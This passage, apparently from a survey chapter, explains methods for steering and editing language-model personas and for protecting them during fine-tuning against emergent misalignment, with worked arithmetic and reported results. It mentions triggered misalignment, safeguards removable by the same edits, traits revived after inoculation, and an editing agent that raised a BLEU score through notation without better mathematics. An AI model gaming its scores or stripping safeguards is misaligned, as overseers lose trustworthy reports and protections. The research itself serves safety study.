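Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and vvᵀ is the square matrix made by multiplying each entry of v by every entry of v. Neither depends on the input, so a researcher can compute (I − vvᵀ)W once and store it in place of W.

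With the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) from earlier examples, I − vvᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Suppose W has the columns (2, 1) and (3, 4), whose projections on v are 2 and 5. Multiplying by I − vvᵀ turns the first column into (0.8, −0.6) and the second into (0, 0), because the second column points along v. For activations a = (1, 1), the original layer writes (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), which has a projection of 7. Subtracting 7v at run time leaves (0.8, −0.6), the same vector the edited layer writes directly.

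The edited layer can no longer write anything along v, but the rest of the model still can. To keep v out of the residual stream altogether, a researcher has to edit every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that stores each token's starting vector. This suits a trait that a developer wants to eliminate, but is less suitable for the Assistant Axis, where the aim is to keep the projection high.

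Capping does keep it high, but it doesn't fit into any existing matrix. The capping formula from the previous section is the same as

h ← h + v × max(τ − h·v, 0)

The max function makes this a rectified linear unit, a simple neuron that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. It compares the projection on v with the threshold τ and adds its output along v. A linear layer with a bias can't replace it, because the layer's push always has the form c + k × projection. With a threshold of 5, the push has to be zero at projections of 6 and 8, so c and k must both be zero. The layer then can't produce the push needed at a projection of 2.

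To make the published caps permanent, a developer would need to add one such unit at each capped layer, which means 8 for Qwen 3 32B and 16 for Llama 3.3 70B. The units would add very few weights to the billions already there, but they would change the model's design. The existing neurons could not reproduce a cap exactly, because their input is a rescaled copy of the residual stream and their output varies smoothly with it.

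### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

All of these edits start from a direction in activation space. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, instead look for a direction among the weights themselves. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait and another copy to show its opposite, then subtract the second set of weights from the first:

w = (weights after training for the trait) − (weights after training against it)

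edited weights = original weights + k × w

A positive k strengthens the trait and a negative k weakens it. Fierro and Roger call this method contrastive weight steering. They collect the training answers with the recipe for trait vectors but delete the system prompts before training, so each copy learns the prompted behavior without needing the prompt.

The subtraction removes whatever both fine-tunes have in common. Suppose a model has only two weights. Training for flattery changes them by (3, 2), and training for bluntness changes them by (3, −2). Both runs raised the first weight by 3, perhaps because both sets of answers were short. Subtracting gives (0, 4), which keeps only what separates flattery from bluntness. Scaling w up or down works because both fine-tunes change the weights only slightly, and a model's behaviour is roughly linear in small weight changes.

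For sycophancy, Fierro and Roger deliberately used test questions that differed more from the training questions than those in earlier steering studies. Activation steering with trait vectors was surprisingly weak on them. It could change a model's tone, but weight steering was better at changing the content of the answer. They also used a toy task about greatest common divisors, in which the user suggests an answer that is always right during training and always wrong in the test. A model that has learned to trust the user therefore fails the test, and weight steering was again better at undoing that trust.

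They also deliberately steered models towards evil. When the models had to choose between an ethical and an unethical option without giving an explanation, activation steering carried over less well than weight steering. When the models reasoned first, activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. This part of the comparison is less secure, though, because the exact format of the reasoning mattered a good deal.

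In another experiment, which involved no persona, Fierro and Roger trained a model on school mathematics problems that it should never refuse, then tried to restore its refusals using only a narrow set of blatantly harmful requests. Weight steering restored refusals to harmful questions written in the style of the mathematics problems, but activation steering based on the same refusals did not. Mixing the refusals into the training data also generalised surprisingly far, so a developer who still controls the training may not need the weight arithmetic.

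The results are good evidence that trait vectors are a weak way to change a model's decisions. They are weaker evidence about activation steering in general, because trait vectors were the main form of it that Fierro and Roger tried. Jin and colleagues found that a trained controller could draw out far more of some traits than a fixed vector could. Fierro and Roger also didn't try steering during fine-tuning, and they checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. But they barely tuned their own method and used only simple training questions, so they regard its results as a lower bound.

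Researchers can use the same direction to monitor training. Fierro and Roger subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights after, and measured the cosine similarity between this change and the weight direction for evil. With a few odd exceptions, the similarity distinguished models fine-tuned on data that causes emergent misalignment from models fine-tuned on control data. The method doesn't require finding a prompt on which the model misbehaves. This could matter for a model that behaves well until a rare trigger appears, because its activations may look normal in every test even though its weights have changed.

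Fierro and Roger are cautious about relying on this. A developer can't work out what to do next from a single, possibly unreliable number for "evilness". The direction comes from misbehaviour that people can recognise, and subtler misbehaviour may not resemble it. The method would also miss a model that reasons its way to a harmful plan during a task without any change in its character, since there would be nothing in the weights to find.

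### Editing single heads and neurons

Contrastive weight steering needs two training runs. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, need none. They start with a trait vector, use it to work out which attention heads and neurons already write along that direction, and edit only those. They compute a separate vector v for the output of each attention block and each MLP, again as a difference of means. Every head or neuron they edit gets a rank-one update:

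W → W + λv̂k̂ᵀ

Here v̂ and k̂ are vectors of length one and λ is a number. For an input x, the edited part adds λ(k̂ · x)v̂ to its usual output. The edit is called "rank-one" because what it adds is always a multiple of the single vector v̂.

The output direction v̂ is the trait vector scaled to length one, so the edit changes the output only along the trait direction. The input direction k̂ is Wᵀv, also scaled to length one. This makes the edit strongest on inputs where the head or neuron already writes most strongly along v. If a head contributes to refusals only on dangerous requests, its edit will also act mostly on dangerous requests, whereas constant steering can't be selective in this way.

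The size of the edit depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the average output of the head or neuron:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / s

The threshold t excludes parts that are weakly connected to the trait, and s controls the overall strength of the edit. A neuron has only one output vector, so the edit moves that vector along v. For example, suppose a neuron has the output vector (2, 1) and a positive average activation, and v is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.89. If t and s are both 0.5, λ is 0.79 and the output vector becomes (2.47, 1.63). A neuron with a similarity of 0.3 would not change. If a part usually writes against v, its λ is negative, and the edit makes it write less strongly against v.

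Sun and colleagues compared their edits with three kinds of activation steering in three settings. They tested refusals on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using harmful requests with automatically generated jailbreak text attached. For truthfulness, they checked whether Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B gave a higher probability to a true answer than to a plausible false one. They also tried to shorten the long reasoning that two models produce before answering. In each setting, they tracked accuracy on unrelated tasks such as mathematics and programming.

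Sun and colleagues report that, at equal accuracy on the unrelated tasks, their method beat the best steering method by 17.2% on refusals, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shorter reasoning. Only one steering method came close, and only for refusals in Mistral. These are good results for a method without training, but the comparison isn't quite even. The team used validation data to tune the edit strength for heads, the edit strength for neurons and how few parts to change. Tuning three settings gives the method more chances to find a good compromise than tuning a single steering strength does.

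The edits that worked best for refusals and truthfulness changed a small number of attention heads, while those for reasoning length changed neurons across many layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model stores these behaviours in different kinds of parts. The formula selects parts by how well their outputs align with v, which alone is only correlational evidence. But when the team varied the edit strengths for heads and neurons separately, truthfulness depended mostly on the strength for heads and reasoning length on the strength for neurons. This shows where an edit can control each behaviour, though an unedited model may also rely on other parts.

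None of the tests involved role-play or a long conversation. The Assistant usually refuses harmful requests and prefers true answers, but a model could do both and still drift into another character. Sun and colleagues also warn that the method works just as well in reverse. Someone with the weights could use it to remove a model's safeguards and pass on the result with no sign of the edit.

### Making a model less responsive to bad instructions

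A system prompt is a poor safeguard against harmful instructions that are themselves in the system prompt. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for the weights that become important when a model follows such an instruction, then weaken them. The method uses no trait vector or training.

For lying, they took 25 general-knowledge questions and paired prompts asking for a false answer with prompts asking for a true one. Some of the false-answer prompts asked for a lie outright, and others presented the false answer as fiction or an honest mistake. They also made similar pairs from 24 true or false statements. They recorded how active every input channel was as the model processed each prompt. A channel is one entry in the list of activations that a weight matrix receives, and it multiplies one column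 of the matrix.

For channel j, they compute

contrast = 0.27 × (activity when asked to lie) − 0.73 × (activity when asked for the truth)

The contrast is positive only if the channel is at least about 2.7 times as active under the instruction to lie. The prompts that ask for lies are slightly longer, but this raises the measured activity by a factor of at most 1.26, so length alone can't make the contrast positive.

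The researchers score each weight by multiplying its size by the contrast of its channel. They take the highest-scoring 4% of weights in every attention and MLP matrix and multiply them all by one number, which they choose for each model using validation questions. Depending on the model, this weakens the weights, sets them to zero or reverses their sign. A setting qualifies only if the model still predicts ordinary text nearly as well as before and still answers honestly when told to be honest.

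They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of questions with instructions to lie. An answer counted as honest if it matched what the unedited model said when asked plainly, and the researchers dropped questions that the model got wrong even then. They used the same method to reduce sexist answers, with 25 pairs of prompts asking for sexist or fair replies. One of the five models was a smaller version in that test. The averages were:

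| | Weight edit | Activation steering | System prompt asking for good conduct | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers, LIARS' BENCH | 84.9% | 78.7% | 77.4% | 63.0% |
| Honest answers, AI Liar | 79.4% | 74.8% | 53.8% | 54.5% |
| Sexist answers (lower is better) | 24.3% | 50.9% | 30.2% | 57.9% |

For honesty, the edit's lead over the best alternative was statistically clear in three of the five models but not in the other two. The edit's effect also varied widely between models, which can't be seen from the averages. On LIARS' BENCH, it raised honest answers in Llama 3.1 8B from 31.0% to 87.7%. In Falcon3 3B, which was already honest 80.9% of the time, it added only ten points.

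Combining the edit with the system prompt that asked for fairness reduced sexist answers to 11.9%. The edit alone leaves about 42% of the original sexist answers, and the prompt alone about 52%. If the two worked independently, together they would leave about 22% of the original sexist answers, or 12.7% of all answers, close to the measured rate. On average, each safeguard seems to prevent many of the sexist answers that the other leaves. This is encouraging, especially as Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues didn't tune the combination. The test had only 116 questions, though, and results varied by model. With both safeguards, Llama gave sexist answers 5.2% of the time and the OLMo 2 model 34.5%.

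The researchers also tried seven ways of phrasing and placing the order to lie. When the order came in an unfamiliar format, the edit kept models more honest than single-layer steering did, but the researchers claim this only for orders within a single turn. In the drift experiments described earlier, the pressure on the persona came from many turns of conversation.

This edit changes a model's character less directly than the others. It weakens weights in channels that are active when the model is ordered to lie, which may make the order less effective without making the model more inclined to be honest. That could be just as useful for protecting a default persona. But because the edit is based partly on requests for fiction, it might also make the model worse at playing characters the user legitimately wants.

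### One matrix behind sycophancy

Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* reports that sycophancy often requires a narrower change than 4% of the weights in nearly every matrix. Changing a single MLP matrix was enough in ten of the eleven open models in the study, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

Noël's method uses the singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

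W = σ₁u₁k₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂k₂ᵀ + …

The u and k vectors have length one, and σ₁, σ₂ and so on are in decreasing order. The first piece covers the input to which the matrix responds most strongly and the output it produces. Noël shrinks or enlarges the dominant part of one matrix. Shrinking it steadily reduced how often the model sided with the user's wrong opinion when it had to choose between two answers. Enlarging it produced sycophancy even on neutral prompts.

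Unlike the other methods in this section, this one doesn't need any examples of sycophancy. Noël finds the layer to edit from the weights alone, using a signal-to-noise ratio that compares the dominant direction of each matrix with the rest. The same ratio limits the strength of the edit. The relative change has to stay far below one divided by the ratio (much less than 10% at a ratio of 10), or it starts to damage other abilities. Within this limit, the edit made Gemma 4 E2B less sycophantic and better at reasoning. Noël also uses the pattern of ratios across layers to classify the behaviour in each model as localised, weakly localised or distributed, which predicts whether editing one layer will work.

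Changing the matrix in either direction changes the behaviour, which is good evidence of control but weaker evidence that the matrix is specific to sycophancy. The decomposition does not use any information about flattery, and the strongest direction in a layer probably serves many purposes, which would explain why large changes hurt the model's abilities. A forced choice is also a narrow test. A model that stops agreeing with wrong answers might still praise a bad poem or encourage a user's delusions, as Qwen did in one of the conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed.

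If the result extends to open-ended conversation, sycophancy would be unusually easy to fix. The result would also contrast with Shone and Dunlap's finding that a model often reaches the same fact by several paths, so that no single part is essential. A habit of giving in to the user could well be simpler to store than a fact. The Assistant has many other traits, and there is no reason yet to think they all depend on one matrix.

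### Edits made by AI agents

In every method so far, people designed the edit. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues instead asked a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to edit Qwen3.5-0.8B's weights to make it better at mathematics, without training it. Qwen often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Its score for following instructions roughly tripled, because this repetition had been spoiling those answers too.

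Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, went through the published logs to see how Astra did it. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It then used the ordinary recipe for a trait vector to get a direction u for looping, and changed some of the columns in the output matrices of two MLPs:

column → column − α × (u · column) × u

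With α = 1 and all columns included, this removes the direction and is the same as replacing W with (I − uuᵀ)W. Astra's final version used α = 6 on 64 columns per layer, so whenever one of these columns would have pushed Qwen towards looping, it now pushes five times as hard the other way. In the two-dimensional example, the column (2, 1) has a projection of 2 on the direction, and α = 6 changes it to −10.

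Removing the direction from every column in the two layers raised Qwen's accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, and the final version reached 55%. Accuracy was only 12.5% when Astra tried a random direction as a control, so the choice of direction mattered. Astra found the direction in 15 minutes, then spent about eight more hours choosing the columns and the strength.

Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. The program looks for the smallest change that pushes hard on looping text and barely affects productive text. Barry also tried a direction computed from Qwen's own answers, with a simple repetition detector to tell looping text from productive text, so that no language model was involved:

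| | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | IFEval (instructions) | Number of weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | none |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

Takehi and colleagues present the edit as a sign that language models will soon optimise weights by reasoning about them. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, reply that Astra behaved like a clever researcher using known steering methods. They show that the edit is a special case of context-dependent activation steering. At each token, it adds the fixed direction u in proportion to how active the edited columns are. That places it between a bias, which adds the same amount at every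 token, and capping, which acts only below a threshold. They improved on Astra's result by training the part that sets the amount. They credit Astra with one good idea of its own. It built the direction from short invented texts, which worked considerably better than Qwen's real answers.

Training is also a strong alternative. Syed's gradient-based edits took 2 to 9 minutes on one graphics processor. When Qwen had room for only 4,096 tokens, they scored 39.5%, compared with 6.7% for Astra's. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored higher, at 52.1% compared with about 46%. Adding half of Syed's edit to Astra's raised the score to 62.2%, so the two edits fix partly different problems.

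Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra worked directly from raw weights only with tiny networks of at most 172,000 weights. In every experiment with a language model it wrote Python programs, and for the mathematics edit it could also run Qwen on up to 50 batches of text. In one experiment that bears directly on personas, Astra had to identify a version of Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, that had become sycophantic. It failed when it could analyse the weights but not run the model, and was right three times out of three when it could also see which earlier words the model attended to in up to 16 texts. An agent auditing a model's character would therefore probably need to run the model, even a very small one.

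The mathematics edit is encouraging for personas because it shows that a very small change in the right direction can alter a model's behavior across thousands of tokens and on tasks that played no part in the search. But looping is a single, obvious fault, and it was hiding an ability Qwen already had. Astra failed to improve the mathematics of Gemma 3, which rarely loops. A model that has drifted or turned malicious may also still have the Assistant's good traits, and removing an obstacle could then bring them back, but nobody has shown that a bad persona blocks good conduct so simply. Character is also much harder to score than a mathematics answer, and an agent that searches for an edit depends entirely on its scores.

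A later experiment raised a model's score without raising its share of correct solutions. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, asked an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to improve how Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solves differential equations. The score was BLEU, which measures how closely the text of an answer matches a reference. In three separate runs, the agent changed at most 0.0084% of the weights. On new problems, BLEU rose by 24% to 32% for one type of equation and about doubled for another. The agent had taught the model to write its formulas in the style of the reference answers, for instance by putting braces around subscripts. Random edits of the same size did almost nothing, and neither did a prompt asking for the same notation.

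One of these edits resembles permanent conditional steering. The agent trained a detector on 85 neurons in the last layer to recognise when a brace might come next. It then changed those neurons' output vectors so that they would write a steering vector at that point and very little otherwise. The detector raised false alarms on only 0.3% of the other tokens. A similar edit could in principle detect the start of persona drift and push the model back, without the extra units that capping needs. However, recognising drift is much harder than predicting a brace, and the push would still be proportional to the neurons' activity, with no exact floor.

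The agent did better with a score that measured what the researchers wanted. When its task was to improve the same model's ability to name the emotion in a short comment, it raised accuracy on new comments from 8.4% to between 39% and 45%. An edit that only made the model answer with a valid label raised accuracy to 16.7%, so most of the gain came from recognising the emotion. Once Koltcov and colleagues knew which weights the agent had chosen, a standard regression without any language model reached 42%, so the agent's main contribution was to find where to make the edit.

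An agent asked to repair a persona would probably get its scores from an LLM judge, which can respond to style as well as substance. The highest-scoring edit might then make a model sound warm, modest and careful without changing its decisions. To catch this, researchers would need a separate test of what the model does, with results that the agent never sees. Koltcov and colleagues used such a test and found that better notation had not led to better mathematics.

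## Protecting the persona during fine-tuning

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers wrote steering into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned every parameter. The edits survived almost intact, but fine-tuning could still undo much of their effect on behaviour, depending on how strongly it pushed against that behaviour. Fine-tuning can also undo a persona that comes from character training. Developers routinely train finished chat models further for new tasks, and emergent misalignment shows that even a narrow dataset can turn the Assistant into a worse character. Several methods therefore intervene only during this further training to protect the persona.

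### Why further training moves the persona

Fine-tuning reduces the loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the training answers. The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and the optimiser uses it to adjust the weights. Nothing in this process favours keeping the Assistant's character. If the training answers are harmful, one way to reduce the loss is to strengthen a malicious character that the model can already represent.

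*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) measured this shortcut in Qwen2.5-32B. Before fine-tuning, the loss on insecure code had a slope of −0.52 along a direction for a misaligned persona, so moving in that direction tended to reduce the loss. The slope along a random direction was about zero. But the slope for secure code along the persona direction was −0.37, which means much of the benefit was unrelated to malice.

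They argue that a model relies on this shortcut most when training can adjust few weights. With LoRA, insecure code made 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights. With all its weights trainable, the model could apparently learn the coding habit separately. Full fine-tuning did not give the same protection against openly harmful data, and training on bad medical advice still made about 22% of answers misaligned.

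### Adding the unwanted trait

Preventative steering applies activation steering only during training, by adding a multiple of a trait vector v to the residual stream. The vector pushes the model towards the trait that the developer wants to avoid, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. Suppose harmful training answers are most likely when the projection on an "evil" direction is 5, and the model's projection is 1. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient pushes the weights to supply the missing 4. If the researcher adds 4v, the projection is already 5, so the gradient along v is zero and the weights change only to fit whatever else is in the data. When the researcher removes the vector after training, the projection returns to 1.

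Adding 6v overshoots. The projection starts at 7, the gradient changes the weights to lower it by 2, and removing the vector leaves it at −1, further from the trait than before fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as relieving the pressure to learn the trait, while *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as shifting away from the trait to compensate. Both descriptions can be right, depending on how much of the vector is added. A real model has no single target projection, and the amount that suits one token may be wrong for the next.

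By the same arithmetic, subtracting the vector during training should backfire. Subtracting 4v starts the projection at −3, so the weights have to learn a shift of 8, and the finished model ends at 9 once the subtraction stops. Drake and Eberstadt tried this while fine-tuning all the weights on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32B model, averaged over three runs each. Random vectors of the same length did not raise the rate.

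In practice, the vector usually goes in at one layer. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a typical set-up for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which adds twice the trait vector after the 20th of 28 layers and trains only a LoRA correction. Kaczér and colleagues used the same model with five times a vector for evil, and fine-tuned it on 5,400 subtly harmful examples from each of four fields. They then asked it general questions and questions from the training field. As a comparison, they trained with inoculation prompting, here a system prompt telling the model to be an evil, malicious assistant. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

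| Training data | General questions: no protection | Vector added | Inoculation prompt | Same field: no protection | Vector added | Inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 51.6% | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 16.5% | 22.7% | 3.9% | 18.1% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 51.7% | 29.7% | 52.5% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 6.2% | 14.7% |

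The vector reduced misalignment on general questions by 96.6% on average, and the models also gave fewer incoherent answers. Each figure comes from a single run, but the effect is too large and consistent to be noise. In three of the four fields, the vector also stopped the model from learning much of the harmful behaviour in the data. A vector could hold back useful learning too, though it didn't on a harmless task, answering questions in Faroese, where accuracy was 48.8% with the vector and 41.6% without.

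The evil vector failed in reinforcement learning, however. Ordinary training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with the vector at a strength of 1, accuracy ended at 66.0%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38.3%. With the inoculation prompt, accuracy still rose to 91.0%. Kaczér and colleagues do not explain the vector's failure. A possible reason is that the model had to write its own attempts while the vector disrupted it, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the answers come from a dataset.

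Preventative steering also looks weaker when the training data consist of the unwanted trait itself. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised trait scores to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest vector they tried, the scores were still:

| | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
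|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Their strongest setting was 3, compared with 5 in Kaczér and colleagues' tests, so a higher setting might have worked better. The method may also be better at stopping a trait from spreading than at stopping a model from learning what every training example demonstrates, which would also explain the difference in results.

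### Projecting the trait out

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes a direction instead of adding one. As Riché and colleagues describe it, a researcher first fine-tunes the model normally and compares its activations before and after. Principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder breaks the difference into candidate directions. A person or a language model reads the text that activates each candidate most and picks those that represent the unwanted concept. The researcher then trains the original model again, with this step at selected layers:

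h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are unwanted directions of length one, at right angles to each other. For a single direction, this is the same projection that a weight edit can make permanent, but here it is applied only during training.

The projection affects the gradient as well as the activations. With a single direction v = (0.6, 0.8), later layers receive nothing along v. In the backward pass, the projection turns a gradient of (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24), which is at right angles to v. Earlier layers therefore get no signal to write more along v, because doing so could not reduce the loss, and the optimiser has to fit the data in some other way. When the projection is removed, whatever the original model wrote along v comes back, but the gradient has not pushed the model to add to it. The method can still fail if the trait has another direction that Q misses, or if layers after the projection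 rebuild the trait.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, CAFT's developers reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. In their own test, Drake and Eberstadt projected out a single persona direction in the general version of Qwen2.5-32B. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction. The gap held in three runs. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the control, so it had learned most of the narrow habit but less of the persona.

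*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a stronger result with directions found before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Since the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. Projecting out these directions throughout training on harmful data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random set of directions left the rate at 27.5%.

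These directions overlap with the Assistant Axis, with an average cosine similarity of 0.565. Nadaf removed the overlap to test whether the projection had worked by disturbing the Assistant in general, and the rate was again 0.0%. Timing mattered much more. Applying the projection only after fine-tuning, while the model generated its answers, removed just 36% of the misalignment.

Blocking the gradient alone was not enough either. When Nadaf blocked weight updates along the same directions but left the activations untouched, misalignment was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the block. One likely reason is that a matrix can write more along v even when its own weights along v don't change, because earlier layers can learn to send it different inputs. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments trained different sets of weights.

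The projection also stopped the model from giving bad advice in the training field, which Nadaf counts as a failure because it was supposed to keep that narrow behaviour. Perhaps a model needs a reckless persona to give reckless advice but not to write insecure code. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which penalises movement along chosen sparse autoencoder features instead of forbidding it, found a similar trade-off. Constraining more features usually reduced both emergent misalignment and learning in the training field.

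### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting, mentioned earlier as a remedy for emergent misalignment, works like preventative steering but uses a sentence instead of a vector. The developer adds a request for the bad behaviour to every training prompt and removes it after training. The request makes the bad answers more likely from the start, so there is less loss for training to reduce by changing the Assistant's character.

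In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment, presenting the code as a legitimate security exercise reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to none out of 800. The results in smaller Qwen models, shown in the table above, were weaker. A prompt can only stand in for a trait that it brings out. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt elicited a behaviour before fine-tuning and how well it inoculated against that behaviour. Safety-trained models often refuse to be evil on request, which may explain the weaker Qwen results. Wording matters too. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts mentioning "malice" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code, while prompts mentioning only "evil" did somewhat worse.

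The bigger problem is that the model can keep the trait and show it under certain prompts. Tan and colleagues brought misalignment back in inoculated models with the system prompt "You write secure code". In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues inoculated models against data that otherwise led them to identify as Hitler. Without a system prompt, 2% of the inoculated models' answers were misaligned, compared with 11% for models without inoculation, but some evaluation prompts raised the inoculated models' rate to 13%. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts used a special "quarantine" token. Mentioning quarantine then raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions close to the training data. Even a prompt that negated the original request often had this effect.

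Similar wording only partly explains why a prompt revives a behaviour after inoculation prompting. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that revival was more likely when a prompt produced activations like those during training, and that this similarity was a better predictor than the text. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. A trait vector has no wording that a user could repeat by accident, but if similar activations cause the revival, a prompt might still happen to imitate the vector's effect.

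Riché and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison, using nine set-ups and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each set-up's training data combined a trait to learn with one to avoid, so a method could not look safe just by preventing learning. In one set-up, the data gave dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, inoculation prompting and preventative steering offered the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and CAFT did worse. For three traits that prompts could not reliably elicit, including hate speech and a new cipher, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked for two of the three.

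Their own method did better still. They trained a LoRA correction to show the bad trait, attached it with frozen weights during the main training, and then discarded it. The simplest form of this method left no new hidden triggers in the three set-ups where inoculation prompting had created them. However, the confidence intervals for the overall comparison are wide, and the CAFT results come from a modified version of CAFT that took its directions from the LoRA correction.

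### How far a trait spreads

A method could reduce misalignment outside the training field simply by making the model learn less inside it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide a way to judge this. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic in one field, then measured the same trait in others. The two rates followed a simple relation:

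Φ⁻¹(rate outside the field) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate inside it)

The probit function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. If a is −1 and b is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time inside the field does so 16% of the time outside it. If the rate inside is 84%, the rate outside is 31%.

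Each pair of fields had its own line, which different models largely shared. The line explained at least 90% of the variance in all 14 main comparisons. It predicted models left out of the fit less well, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the size of the LoRA correction mostly moved models along the line, so the trait spread less only because the models learned it less.

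For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training only the first three. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope b was 0.37, compared with 0.63. Sycophancy spread almost completely to other fields whichever layers were trained.

Activation steering did not follow the same pattern. The team took a vector for unsafe advice from a fine-tuned model and added it to the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one layer at a time. Steering worked best in the middle layers, but the slopes were noisy and showed no consistent trend with depth. So the layer where a vector most easily brings out a trait is a poor guide to which layers a developer should train or freeze.

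This experiment steered a finished model, so it does not test vectors added during training. Kaczér and colleagues' medical results give a rough idea of that case. The vector reduced misaligned answers to medical questions from 51.7% to 29.7%. On a line with a slope of 1, that would lower the rate on general questions from 19.8% to about 8%, but it fell to 0.2%. Weaker learning therefore explains only part of the protection, unless the line for general questions is much steeper than those Mukherjee and colleagues found.

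### Naming the trait and finding its direction

All three methods require a developer to know what to prevent. An inoculation prompt has to describe the trait, and a trait vector needs examples with and without it. CAFT can suggest candidates from the fine-tuned model, but someone still has to recognise the bad ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) lists the need for human interpretation of each model as one of CAFT's drawbacks.

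The direction also has to be the one that training would use. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers made a finished OLMo model trained on bad medical advice less misaligned by removing its own misalignment direction. Removing a direction taken from a version of the same model trained on insecure code made the medical model more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt likewise found that removing a direction learned from insecure code did not repair a model trained on medical advice. Removing an ordinary trait vector didn't help the medical model either, even though that vector could make healthy models misaligned. Some single features could also control the behavior without the model relying on them.

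Nadaf's result is more hopeful, because those directions came from the original model and still blocked misalignment caused by data that wasn't used to find them. But it covers only one model and a kind of recklessness that Nadaf already knew to look for. When a developer doesn't know which trait to expect, a cruder method may be more useful. Kaczér and colleagues used no directions and instead added 5% randomly chosen harmless conversations to the harmful data. Misalignment on general questions fell by about 87% on average.

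## Whether a direction keeps its meaning across languages, roles and strengths

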